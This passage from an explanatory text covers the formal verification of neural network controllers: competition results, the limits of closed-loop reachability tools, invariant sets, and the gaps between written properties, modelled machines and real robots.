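To make this manageable, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. That left a finite number of inputs, so the program could run the network on each one. They then made the rounding finer until they found near collisions that also happened with unrounded inputs. These occurred even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed. With stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded version safe.

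### How large a system can be

The best recent evidence about networks on their own comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition included the networks for unmanned aircraft, which have about 13,000 parameters each. Three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

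The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and the winning tool proved all 18 properties set for that network. But these properties concerned small changes to particular photographs. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large for proof, and this is still roughly true for broad properties. On a set of 60 deliberately hard questions about image classifiers, some of them much smaller, the best tool settled only 38.

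Closed-loop proofs reach their limits much sooner. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 standard problems. The table lists some of these problems and the time CLIPPER took on each.

| System | Variables describing its state | Hidden layers in the controller | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
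| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 units | 3 s | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 layers of 64 units | 6 s | Proved in 865 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 units | 40 s | No tool succeeded |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 layers of 64 units | 5 s | No tool succeeded |

The drone's controller has only about 9,300 parameters, and CLIPPER handled a controller of almost the same size for the rigid body. But the drone has twice as many state variables, and the proof has to cover a longer period. Errors in the calculated sets can build up at each step until the sets are too large to be useful. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also lists scale as a current challenge for verifying learned systems, along with building a correct model of the surroundings.

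A proof can avoid following every step by using a set of safe states that the machine can never leave. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set one step later, a machine that starts there stays safe indefinitely. The competition included questions of this kind for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 questions, half of them by finding a counterexample. Someone must first find a suitable set, usually by training another network to describe it.

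These methods also need more information than testing does. Mazouni and colleagues found that several proof methods for learned policies require the network's internal parameters, a formal model of the task, or both. A customer who buys a robot with a sealed controller can test it but may be unable to prove anything about how it behaves.

### The written property and the modelled machine

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. Suppose an engineer proves that the example robot's front bumper never touches anything. A policy that always drives backwards could satisfy that property in every room, so the proof would be correct even though the robot still backs into furniture. This is the oracle problem again, and covering every possible situation doesn't solve it.

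A proof also applies to a model of the machine rather than the machine itself. If the model of the example robot leaves out the response delay described earlier, the real robot may hit a wall that the modelled robot provably can't reach. Akinwande and colleagues analysed versions of their 12 systems that move in separate time steps, so their proofs don't cover what happens between steps.

Cameras are particularly hard to model because nobody can write down every image a camera might produce. Akinwande and colleagues describe an emergency-braking problem in which a neural network generates the images from the distance to the obstacle and four other numbers. A proof about that system covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not show the effects of low sun or a dirty lens. Even with this limited set of images, an earlier method left 38.7 percent of the combinations of speed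 and distance undecided.

The software that produces the proof can be wrong too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues point out that many proof methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. If a network scores two actions almost equally, it may therefore choose a different action on the robot than in the proof. Running a second, independently written tool is a sensible precaution.

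A failed safety proof does not necessarily mean that a failure is likely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that reachability analysis classifies a system as unsafe even if the only sequence of events leading to a failure is extremely unlikely, such as a pilot accelerating in just the wrong way every second. The engineer then needs to estimate how likely that sequence is, which again means relying on sampling and its assumptions.

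Retraining invalidates a proof as well as a test record, but a computer can attempt the proof again without anyone running the robot. The engineers also have to test the assumptions in the model. If the proof for the example robot assumes a response within 0.1 seconds and braking of at least 1 metre per second squared, they can measure both on the real robot, with a low battery and on the slipperiest floor in its operating domain. The runtime monitor can keep checking both assumptions during use and slow the robot down if either fails.
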